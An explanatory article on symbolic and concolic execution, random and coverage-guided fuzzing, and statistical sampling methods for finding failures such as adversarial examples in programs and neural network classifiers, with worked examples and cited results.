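# Symbolic execution and the limits of random testing for finding neural network failures

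## What is symbolic execution?

Symbolic execution is a method of testing computer programs. A tool runs the program on a symbol, like the x in algebra, instead of a particular input, and records the conditions the symbol must meet for the program to take one path rather than another. A second tool, called a solver, then looks for an actual input that meets those conditions. Computer scientists came up with the idea in the 1970s for ordinary software. It became practical about thirty years later, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most of today's AI.

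The main alternative to symbolic execution is simpler. Testers run the program on many random inputs, or random variations on existing ones, and check for failures. They call this fuzzing when they automate it. It takes little computing time and often works well, but it finds only the failures that those inputs happen to trigger. Symbolic execution starts from a behaviour and works back to an input that would cause it, and it can sometimes show that no such input exists. However, the computing time it needs can grow much faster than the size of the program.

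### Classifiers and their failures

Most of the neural networks that researchers have tested this way are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". It computes the label through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a fixed number (a weight), sums the products and another constant (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function. A very common activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

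*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer, and every bias is zero. On the input (0, 1), the three weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1. The ReLUs turn these into 1, 0 and 1, so the middle neuron is off and the other two are on. Real networks work the same way, with thousands or millions of neurons.

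The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input number changes a little. Anyone who has the weights can compute it quickly and see which pixels to brighten or darken to lower the score for "cat". Testers use the gradient to search for failures, but the search may not find any, since the rates are only reliable close to the current input.

A failure is an input on which the network breaks a stated requirement. To recognise one, a tester needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output on a test is acceptable. An oracle is easy to write for a sorting program, because it can check that the list is in order, but hard to write for an image classifier, because nobody has a formula for what counts as a cat. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the general difficulty, usually called the oracle problem, as the fact that checking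 the result of a test is sometimes extremely hard or impossible.

The usual way around it is to borrow a label from an input that already has one. As *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the tester starts from a labelled image, the seed input, and changes its pixels slightly enough that the correct label should stay the same. The size of the change must stay below a constant ε, which the tester picks by hand so that a person would barely see the difference. Size can mean the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). The permitted changes make up the perturbation budget, and an input within the budget that the network labels differently from its seed is an adversarial example.

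If ε is too large, some permitted changes will turn a handwritten 3 into something that people read as an 8, and the oracle will count a correct answer as a failure. The requirement also covers only one input at a time, so showing that no adversarial example exists near one photograph doesn't show that none exists near another. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) distinguishes this local adversarial robustness from global robustness, which concerns all test inputs.

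Testers also set test objectives, which are conditions that at least one test should meet, such as "activate this neuron" or "change the label". An input that activates a neuron exercises a part of the network that earlier tests may not have activated, but it isn't necessarily a failure. An input within the budget that changes the label is a failure under the oracle just described, which is why label change under a small perturbation has become the standard case.

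### One bad input in four billion

The method itself is easier to follow on an ordinary program than on a network. Here is one in the language C, with a single branch:

```
void scale(int x) {
    int y = 3 * x + 1;
    if (y == 1000)
        abort();        /* the failure */
}
```

The input x is a 32-bit integer, so it can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. Exactly one of them makes the program abort.

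A normal run of the program with x = 5 computes y = 16, compares 16 with 1000, and finishes without failing. This concrete run tests only one value of x. A random tester repeats the process with new values, and each try has a 1 in 2^32 chance of triggering the failure. After a million tries, the chance of having found it is still only roughly 1 in 4,300.

In the symbolic run, x holds a symbol, α, instead of a number. After the first line, y is the expression 3α + 1. At the if-statement, some values of α lead to the abort and others do not, so the tool follows both branches. It records the condition 3α + 1 = 1000 on the branch that aborts and 3α + 1 ≠ 1000 on the other. Each of these is a path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy to follow that path. The tool passes the first condition to a solver, which returns α = 333. Running the real program with x = 333 confirms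 the failure.

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, set out the general procedure. The path condition starts as "true". When execution reaches an if-statement, the tool checks whether the path condition already determines the result of the test. If the path condition is α > 10 and the program tests whether α > 5, the test must be true, so execution continues down that branch. If the path condition is only α > 0, the test could be true or false, so execution forks into two copies. One copy adds α > 5 to its path condition, and the other adds α ≤ 5.

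Because of this bookkeeping, every path that the tool completes is followed by at least one real input, and no input follows two paths. The forks therefore divide the inputs into separate classes, and one symbolic run covers every input in its class. King also pointed out that running the program on numbers gives the same result as running it on symbols and substituting the numbers afterwards. Without that property, we could infer little about the real program from an answer about α.

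King and his colleagues at IBM had been building a system called EFFIGY since 1973. He acknowledged its limits. For most programs the tree of forks is infinite because of loops, so EFFIGY let the user choose a branch at each fork. Deciding whether a path condition determines the outcome of a test requires theorem proving, which King described as "mechanically impossible" even for modest programming languages.

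### What solvers accept

A set of conditions is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of them true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) gives an unsatisfiable example, a function that aborts only if x = y and y = x + 10. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, so no further testing is needed to confirm that the abort is unreachable, which random testing could never prove.

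A solver can also run out of time before determining whether any input follows the path. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) notes that the tester then has to abandon the path, which may still contain a bug.

A solver can only settle problems stated in conditions it accepts. A linear-programming solver takes a list of linear equations and inequalities over real numbers, all of which must hold at once. "Linear" means that unknowns may be multiplied by constants and added together, but not multiplied by each other. The user can also give the solver a linear quantity to minimize or maximize. These solvers are fast, but the basic form of the problem cannot express "or". For example, x ≠ 5 means that x is below 5 or above 5, so the user has to split it into two problems.

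SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept formulas that use "and", "or" and "not" to combine conditions from several branches of mathematics, including linear arithmetic, arrays and fixed-width computer integers. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, show how such a solver works on a small example: a is not at least 3, and either a is at least 3 or a is at least 5. The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as two true-or-false variables. The formula then has a solution, with "a ≥ 3" false and "a ≥ 5" true. A specialised arithmetic routine checks this solution and rejects it, because a number below 3 cannot be 5 or more. The solver adds that fact to the formula as a new rule and tries again. Now no assignment satisfies the formula, so it is unsatisfiable. Handling "or" matters for neural networks because every ReLU is either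 on or off.

The solutions a solver can find also depend on how it models numbers. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) uses a program that branches when x × 2 equals 12, for which a solver returns x = 6. On a 32-bit machine, x = −2,147,483,642 also works, because doubling it overflows and wraps round to 12. A solver must model 32-bit integers, rather than ideal whole numbers, to find this second answer. Multiplying unknowns together remains hard for every kind of solver. Floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals in which neural networks compute, are also hard, and Bailey and Nicholas report that many solvers only approximate them.

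### Concolic testing

For about three decades, conditions that were hard to solve and the number of possible paths kept symbolic execution out of everyday use. Better solvers and the mixing of symbolic runs with real ones made it practical. Godefroid and his co-authors combined the two kinds of run in DART, a testing tool for C programs. Later the same year, Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) extended the approach in *CUTE* to programs that use pointers and linked data, and named it concolic, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

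*DART* illustrates the loop with a function that takes two integers, x and y. The function first checks whether x ≠ y and, if so, whether 2x = x + 10. If both hold, it aborts. DART runs the function on a random input, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, and records each branch taken as a condition on x and y. This run gives x ≠ y and then 2x ≠ x + 10. DART keeps the first condition, negates the last, and uses a solver to find an input with x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The solver returns x = 10 and leaves y unchanged, and the function aborts on this new input. If it had not aborted, DART would have recorded the branches from the second run and continued negating and solving until no untried branch remained.

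A second demonstration compares DART with random search. The program is a toy air-conditioning controller that receives numbered messages. Message 0 means the room is hot, and message 3 means somebody has closed the door. The controller switches the cooling on if the room is already hot when the door closes, but its author forgot to handle the opposite order, so a 3 followed by a 0 leaves a hot, closed room with the cooling off. DART found that pair on its seventh run, in under a second. Random search had not found it after hours, since the chance of drawing the right two 32-bit messages is 1 in 2^64.

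The real run also helps when a condition is too hard to solve. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing* (Cadar and Sen, 2013) gives the example of a program that compares x with the remainder when y × y is divided by 50, and supposes that the solver cannot multiply unknowns. Purely symbolic execution can get no further. A concolic tool has just run the program with actual values, say x = 22 and y = 7, so it can replace y with 7. The remainder is then 49, and the condition becomes x = 49, which any solver can handle.

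Because this shortcut fixes y at 7, the tool may miss paths that need another value of y. A simplified condition can also be wrong about where the next input will lead, so that the program takes a path the tool did not predict. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) mentions a study in which the rate of such divergences was above 60 per cent. DART records whether it has ever taken a shortcut like this. If it reports a bug, the bug is real, because an actual run produced it. If it stops without reporting a bug and has taken no shortcuts, it has exercised every path and no input causes an abort. In all other cases, it keeps running until somebody stops it.

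The best-known demonstration on real software came three years later in *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008), which tested the 89 programs of GNU Coreutils. These programs are the basic commands of many Unix systems and some of the most heavily tested code in existence. Like King's procedure, the KLEE tool follows both sides of each fork, but it executes operations on known values normally. Its tests covered on average more than 90 per cent of the lines in each program. Across a total of 452 programs, it found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in Coreutils for more than 15 years. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools at Microsoft found nearly 30 per cent of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed the bugs these tools found.

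### Path explosion

KLEE could not finish exploring these programs. Cadar and colleagues report that even small programs produced tens of thousands of simultaneous forks within minutes. The command hostid, which prints a number identifying the machine, reached 95,982.

The number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with the number of checks it makes, a problem called path explosion. Suppose a program checks k bytes of its input one after another, testing whether the first is an A, whether the second is a B, and so on. (Bailey and Nicholas note that device drivers and file parsers often look like this.) No check affects any other, so every combination of outcomes is possible, and the program has 2^k paths. That is 8 paths for 3 checks, just over a million for 20, and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100, which is far more than any computer could explore.

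Taking each of the k branches both ways still takes only two inputs, one that passes every check and one that fails every check. Testing is harder when a failure depends on one particular combination of branches, or when somebody wants proof that no combination causes a failure. Ordinary programs also have fewer possible paths than their number of branches suggests, because the branches tend to depend on one another. Cadar and Sen describe experiments on medium-sized applications in which often fewer than 20 per cent of the branches that depended on the input could go both ways.

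A tool can also merge paths. If an if-statement only picks between two values, the tool can write the choice into a single formula and continue without forking. In a loop with N rounds, this may cut 2^N paths to one. But the solver then has to handle one large formula with many "or"s instead of many small formulas without any. This shifts work to the solver, which already takes up most of the running time in tools like KLEE.

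Many testers therefore run a fuzzer until it stops reaching new code, then use symbolic execution to get past the branch where it stuck. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) still names path explosion and slow solvers as the main limits, and much of the newest research uses large language models for part of the work. One such system, PALM, which *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) reviews, replaces the SMT solver with a language model that proposes inputs based on an executable version of each path. Testers can easily check a proposed input by running the program on it. If none of the proposed inputs works, however, the path may still be possible, and there is no solver to rule it out by returning "unsatisfiable".

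## Why do random tests give no guarantee?

In their survey of neural network safety, Huang and colleagues accept that mutation and fuzzing produce a great deal of test data, but object that "there is no guarantee that certain test objectives will be satisfied". For example, a day of fuzzing may not produce an input that activates a particular neuron. The objection is correct, but random testing still often works. Whether it does depends mostly on the probability that a single test meets the objective.

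### How many tests are enough?

Suppose each random test meets the objective with probability p, independently of the others. One test misses with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is less than 1, this probability shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so no number of random tests makes success certain.

A tester who will accept a 5 per cent chance of missing needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n comes to about 3/p. If one random input in a thousand meets the objective, the tester needs about 3,000 tests. The C program in the previous section, which aborts on one input in 2^32, needs nearly 13 billion. (Trying all 4.3 billion values in order would be cheaper, and certain to work. That isn't an option for images. A greyscale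 picture of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^1888 possible versions.)

The formula also gives an upper bound on p from test results. If n independent tests find no failures, p is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million tests without a failure therefore bound p at about 3 in a million. The confidence level means that if p were any larger, that many tests would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Whether the bound is low enough depends on the use. A system that handles a billion inputs a day could satisfy it and still fail 3,000 times a day.

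Measuring p takes many more tests than finding one failure. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability near 10^−r with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10^(r+2) samples. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n tests, so an error of 10 per cent requires about a hundred failures.

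These figures apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image classifiers keep the correct label when random noise is added to the image. One was a ResNet-18, a common type of network, trained in the ordinary way on small colour photographs. It kept the label 61.65 per cent of the time with uniform noise of size 0.1, but only 44.2 per cent of the time with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of the same nominal size, so either figure would mislead somebody who expected the other kind of noise.

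### What a clean run leaves open

The number of tests needed to find a failure depends on p, which the tester doesn't know beforehand. The tester can plan to run a million tests and, if they all pass, rule out any p above 3 in a million, but can't plan how many tests to run to find the failure. After a million clean tests, the tester still can't tell whether another million would be worth running.

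There may also be no failure to find. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) examines 500 requirements on the behaviour of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough for exact methods to settle every requirement, and they showed that 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Random testing, with ten billion inputs per requirement, found violations of 164. The remaining 336 included 8 that can be violated, and the random tests alone could not distinguish these from the 328 that cannot.

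The same is true of any quantity a tester estimates by sampling. If a random sample of loan applicants turns up no unfair decision, the measured bias is zero, but the true bias may not be.

Finally, p depends on how the tester makes the inputs. If the mutation rules can't produce a certain input, its probability is zero, however long the fuzzer runs. Testers still need such rules, because an input that has been changed too much no longer fits the label it took from its seed. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a fuzzer for image classifiers, allows each image only one geometric change, such as a rotation or a shift. It allows repeated changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise, provided that either few pixels change or no pixel changes by much. Under these rules, it can't find a failure that needs both a rotation and a shift.

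### A neuron that random inputs almost never activate

One can easily construct an objective that random testing will practically never meet. For example, a neuron in the first hidden layer could add up d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and have a bias of −(d − 0.01). Its ReLU is on only when the inputs sum to more than d − 0.01, which requires all of them to be very close to 1.

If each input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the amount by which it falls short of 1 is also uniform between 0 and 1. The neuron is on when these shortfalls add up to less than 0.01. With two inputs, the pairs of shortfalls that turn it on form a small triangle in the corner of a unit square, so the probability is the triangle's area, 0.01²/2, or 5 × 10^−5. With three inputs, they form a corner of a unit cube with volume 0.01³/6. With d inputs, the probability is 0.01^d/d!, where d! is the product of the whole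 numbers from 1 to d.

| Inputs (d) | Probability per random test | Tests for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 18 million |
| 5 | 8 × 10^−13 | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^−27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

At a billion tests a second, the tests in the last row would take about 34 billion years. Ten inputs is very few, since even a small greyscale image has hundreds of pixels.

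A linear-programming solver can handle this problem easily. Every input must lie between 0 and 1, and the inputs must sum to at least, say, d − 0.009. Setting every input to 1 satisfies both conditions. If the neuron's threshold is raised from d − 0.01 to d + 0.01, no inputs can reach it, and the solver reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable. If the two neurons had ten inputs each, random testing would show no difference between them.

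The example favors the solver. Anyone who looked at the weights would try an input of all ones, and so would a tester who routinely tried extreme values. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs have already passed through other ReLUs, so a single linear condition no longer describes when the neuron is on.

### Why noise misses the worst case

A second calculation concerns the most common objective, changing the label with a small perturbation. Suppose a score is the equally weighted sum of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and the tester may raise or lower each pixel by a fixed amount, which changes the score by one unit.

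If the tester picks the direction for each pixel at random, most of the changes cancel out. The total change in the score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √784, or 28 units. If the tester lowers every pixel instead, the score falls by 784 units, which is 28 times that standard deviation.

Suppose the label changes once the score has fallen by 392 units, half of the worst case. For random noise, that is 14 standard deviations from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the probability that n random signs add up to t or more is at most exp(−t²/2n). Here the bound is exp(−98), or about 3 × 10^−43, so tests with random noise will never find this failure in practice. A tester who has the weights can work out the right direction and cause the failure in one step, using only half of the permitted change.

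The gap between random noise and the worst case is largest when all the weights are equal. If one pixel had all the weight, random noise would reach the worst case half the time. In general, the worst case is between 1 and √n times the standard deviation, so the gap can widen as images get larger. Real networks aren't linear, but they may be close to linear over small changes.

*PRBench* reports the same pattern in a real network. Under uniform noise of size 0.03, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept its label on 97.64 per cent of noisy copies, averaged over the images it had classified correctly. Under attacks that use the gradient to choose the perturbation, it got at most 0.01 per cent of the test images right. A copy that Zhang and colleagues trained on images with uniform noise added scored 99.12 per cent under noise, but still got almost no images right under the strongest attacks. Another copy,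 trained on adversarial examples, scored 99.63 per cent under noise and between 46 and 51 per cent under attack. A random test would barely distinguish these two copies, although the second is far more robust to attack.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzers for ordinary software do better than blind guessing by using feedback. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further. This method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because a network runs mostly the same code whatever the input. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted the idea in *TensorFuzz* by looking at neuron values instead.

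TensorFuzz records a list of neuron values for each input, often just the scores in the last layer. It then finds the most similar list among the inputs it has already saved, and counts the new input as new coverage if the distance between the two lists is greater than a set amount. Odena and Goodfellow decided against a more obvious measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated, because they considered it too easy to satisfy. They cite a finding that 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits activate nearly every neuron in a digit classifier, after which neuron coverage can no longer guide testing.

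The fuzzer starts with a collection of seed inputs and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an input from the collection, favouring those it added recently.
2. It mutates the input. For an image, it adds random noise, which the user can limit to a perturbation budget. For text, it deletes, inserts or replaces a random character.
3. It runs the network on the result and saves the new input to the collection if it counts as new coverage.
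4. It checks whether the input meets the objective, such as making two networks disagree, and reports it if so.

Odena and Goodfellow tried this on three problems. For the first, they trained a digit classifier with deliberately careless arithmetic that could produce "not a number", an error value. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten of its runs. Random search never triggered it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each, so the faulty network passed a million random tests.

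The second problem was to find images on which a network and a compressed copy of it disagree. The copy stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and the two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz found a nearby image that caused a disagreement for 70 per cent of the images it started from, while random search found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations. In the third experiment, each method had 24 hours to make a small text-generating network produce words from a list of ten forbidden ones. TensorFuzz made it produce six of the words, and random search one. Both methods also made the network repeat itself. This comparison rests on one run of each method, and all three networks were small even for 2018, but TensorFuzz did better than random search in all three experiments.

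*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), another fuzzer from that year, replaced random mutation with the gradient. It changed each image in the direction that raises the scores of rival labels, lowers the score of the original label, and increases the values of selected neurons. DLFuzz needs only one network, whereas DeepXplore, an earlier tool, looks for disagreements between several networks trained for the same task. In a comparison on six networks, DLFuzz produced on average 338.59 per cent more adversarial examples than DeepXplore, with perturbations 89.82 per cent smaller. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 of its adversarial examples and found none in which the object had become something else. The test used only 20 images per network. Neuron coverage was only 2.86 per cent higher on average, so the gradient probably accounts for most of the gain.

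### What guidance can and cannot do

Feedback helps because it breaks a rare event into steps. Suppose a failure requires four changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a test. Without feedback, all four have to happen at once, which takes about 10^12 tests on average. A fuzzer that detects and saves each change needs about 1,000 tests per step, or 4,000 in total. But this works only if the coverage measure registers the intermediate steps. In the C program that aborts when y equals 1000, the values 999 and 5 take the same branch, so tracking branches doesn't show that 999 is closer to triggering the failure.

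Xie and colleagues ran the largest of these early experiments, with seven networks, six coverage criteria and 24 hours for each run. One criterion divides each neuron's normal range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. DeepHunter raised that coverage from 28.8 to 75.8 per cent on average. Another criterion counts values outside the normal range, where unusual behaviour seems more likely. Coverage there rose from 0.4 to 10.8 per cent, which left almost nine-tenths of the objectives unmet after a day of guided search. DeepHunter cannot determine how many of those are impossible to meet.

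Guidance can even make testing worse. On a ResNet-20 network, DeepHunter found between 6,100 and 7,900 different failures with each of five other criteria, but none when guided by neuron coverage. After 24 batches of images, no mutation activated a new neuron, so the fuzzer stopped saving inputs. From then on, it made only single changes to the images it already had, and its cautious mutation rules kept those changes too small to cause an error. Someone who ran only this version would have seen no failures in a day of testing, even though the network had thousands that DeepHunter could find with other criteria.

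Later work has mostly tried to improve the search. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) note in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that coverage criteria can conflict, since tests that keep neurons in their normal range do not push them outside it. Their fuzzer optimizes for several criteria at once and starts less often from images it has already used. They report coverage gains of about 12 per cent on a large network and about 40 per cent on small ones.

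A guided fuzzer chooses each test based on earlier ones, so its tests are not independent samples from a fixed distribution. The formula (1 − p)^n and the rule of three therefore no longer apply. A million guided tests without a failure may be better evidence that a network is sound than a million blind random ones, but only the random tests give an upper bound on p.

### Statistical guarantees from sampling

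Blind random testing therefore has advantages that cleverer searches lack. The rule of three doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs it takes, so it works as well for a model with billions of weights as for one with ten neurons. It applies to any architecture, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights. Each test takes one run of the network. Random testing also runs the software that people will use. Odena and Goodfellow note that Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, treats matrix multiplication as exactly linear, whereas real computers round their results.

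A bound on the probability of failure may be enough for many purposes. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that because training is a random process, a trained network is very unlikely to be right on every input. They think it reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very improbable inputs. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation within the budget leaves the label unchanged. Zhao argues that this measure of how common adversarial examples are is often more useful than worst-case robustness, which depends on whether any exist.

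Random testing may be good enough when perturbations are accidental, such as those from dust on a camera lens, but not when an attacker is searching for the worst possible one. In the example with 784 pixels, random noise had a probability of at most 3 × 10^−43 of causing the failure, but an attacker with the network's weights would find it immediately.

Even when inputs are chosen at random, very rare failures take too many samples to measure directly. Webb and colleagues dealt with this by adapting multi-level splitting, a technique that goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. The method first measures how close each input is to failing. If failure means a change of label, the measure is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, and the input fails when this difference reaches zero. The method draws, for example, 10,000 random inputs and keeps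 the 1,000 closest to failing. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from failure than the furthest of the 1,000. It then repeats the process, and each round reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last. If half of the inputs fail after six rounds, the estimated failure probability p is 0.1^6 × 0.5, or 5 in ten million.

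On the collision network, this method found a violation of all 172 requirements that had one, including the 8 that ten billion random samples had missed. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. The method benefits from feedback, as a fuzzer does, but it still produces an estimate of p, which is reliable only if the random moves explore the remaining region well. If no failure exists, the rounds would go on forever, so the tester has to stop at some minimum probability and treat anything below it as zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of failure may be below that minimum without being zero, or that failures may exist on a set of inputs with a probability of exactly zero.

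A more recent proposal needs fewer samples because it assumes a shape for the distribution. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set a maximum failure probability for AI systems and that developers show by sampling that they meet it. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 per working hour. By the rule of three, testing directly to that standard would take about three billion hours without a failure. Their tool, RoMA, instead perturbs an input at random many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label each time. If these values follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often the confidence would cross the failure threshold. It can therefore estimate a failure probability even when the sample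 contains no failures.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact values on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, in under 16 minutes. But the estimates are reliable only if the assumption holds, and they say it does not always, for example when typing errors are added to a language model's input. A sample also can't confirm the shape of the curve beyond its most extreme values, where the rarest failures are. Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown by learning a deliberately pessimistic one to test against.

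Sampling can also produce a worst-case guarantee if the tester changes the classifier. In randomized smoothing, the tester runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much for any network. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below r, even one chosen by an attacker, can overturn a label whose share of the vote is above Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, that share is about 61 per cent. However, the guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, and it holds only with a stated confidence because the tester has to estimate the share from a sample.

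The certificate also usually takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image, according to Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. With those settings, they could certify 70.06 per cent of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then replaced the certificate with a simpler check, which they adjusted on a separate set of images so that it would wrongly approve no more than 5 per cent of future inputs on average. This took 51 runs per image, including the vote, and approved 56.11 per cent of images. The check needs fewer runs because it gives up the guarantee for each individual image, so a user knows that wrong approvals are uncommon overall but not whether a particular image was wrongly approved.

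Mangal and colleagues expected that sampling would eventually have to be combined with symbolic analysis, because unlikely failures take too many samples to measure. Several recent methods combine the two. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, then divides the inputs into regions and calculates a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem according to the values that neurons take before their activation functions, and estimates the probability of each part from 100,000 samples. Its confidence was above 99.99 per cent for more than 99.5 per cent of the problems it solved. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses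 samples to estimate the range of each neuron, which gives tighter limits on the output than calculation alone, at a stated level of confidence. Unlike plain random testing, splitting on neurons and bounding their values require access to the inside of the network.

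## How is a neural network executed symbolically?

Symbolic execution follows the branches of a program. In a neural network, the branches are the ReLUs, and the rest of the computation is the same multiplications and additions for every image. Each ReLU acts as an if-statement that checks whether its input is positive, so a network with a thousand ReLUs amounts to a program with a thousand if-statements.

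Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called DeepCheck on this observation. It translates a trained network into an ordinary program that gives the same output on every input, and then applies symbolic execution to that program. In C, the code for one neuron looks roughly like this:

```
val = b;                          /* the bias */
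for (j = 0; j < n; j++)
    val = val + w[j] * prev[j];   /* weighted sum */
if (val > 0)
    out = val;                    /* neuron on */
else
    out = 0;                      /* neuron off */
```

The loop over the previous layer's neurons adds no branches because their number is fixed. The tree of forks is therefore finite, unlike the trees King faced in most programs with loops. Each input takes one side of every if-statement, and its activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on or off, identifies its path. Even images that look different follow the same path if they have the same pattern.

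### Why each path is linear

The activation pattern determines whether each ReLU passes its value on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Both are linear operations, and so is the weighted sum in each neuron. A chain of linear operations is linear, so on a given path the value of every neuron equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the network's inputs, with fixed weights.

DeepCheck works out these multiples, or coefficients, while it runs the network on an actual image. It keeps a list for each neuron, with one coefficient per pixel. Each pixel's list has a 1 in that pixel's position and zeros elsewhere. To get a neuron's list, the tool takes a weighted sum of the lists from the previous layer, using the same weights it uses for the values. If the neuron is off, the tool resets its list to zeros. At the last layer, the list for each score shows how much that score would change if any one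 pixel increased by one unit and the pattern of on and off neurons stayed the same.

The path condition contains one linear inequality for each ReLU. If a neuron has the constant B and the coefficients C1, C2 and so on, its if-statement becomes B + C1·x1 + C2·x2 + … > 0 when the neuron is on, and the same expression ≤ 0 when it is off. The tester also adds conditions that require a different label and conditions that keep each input in its permitted range, since a solver could otherwise return a pixel darker than black.

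Suppose the network has labelled an image "3". The label changes if any of the other nine scores exceeds the score for 3. This condition is an "or" of nine inequalities, so a tester using linear programming solves up to nine problems, one for each rival label. If one of them has a solution, running the real network on it should confirm the failure. If none has a solution, no permitted input with that activation pattern gets a different label.

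### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

s = 0.6 − h1 − 2·h2

The network accepts an input if the score s is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise. For the seed input, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the weighted sums are 0.25 and −0.25, so h1 is 0.25, h2 is 0, and s is 0.35. The network therefore accepts the seed. It must also accept every other input with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 = 0.25.

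With x2 = 0.25, the two sums become x1 − 0.25 and x1 − 0.75. The symbolic run forks at the first if-statement. On the branch where h1 is off, x1 is at most 0.25, so x1 − 0.75 can't be positive. The path condition determines the second test, so by King's rule the tool doesn't fork again. On the branch where h1 is on, x1 lies between 0.25 and 1, so either outcome of the second test is possible and the tool follows both.

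| h1 | h2 | Values of x1 | Score s | Lowest s on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| on | off | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.85 − x1 | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |
| on | on | 0.75 to 1 | 2.35 − 3·x1 | −0.65 |

The seed follows the path where only h1 is on. A failure there requires 0.85 − x1 < 0, or x1 > 0.85, but the path condition requires x1 ≤ 0.75, so the two conditions are unsatisfiable together. When both neurons are on, the score is 0.6 − (x1 − 0.25) − 2·(x1 − 0.75) = 2.35 − 3·x1, which is negative when x1 is above about 0.783. A solver might return x1 = 0.8. Running the network on that value gives h1 = 0.55, h2 = 0.05 and s = −0.05, which confirms the failure.

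The table also proves that the network accepts every x1 in the rest of the range, from 0 up to about 0.783, because no other pattern exists.

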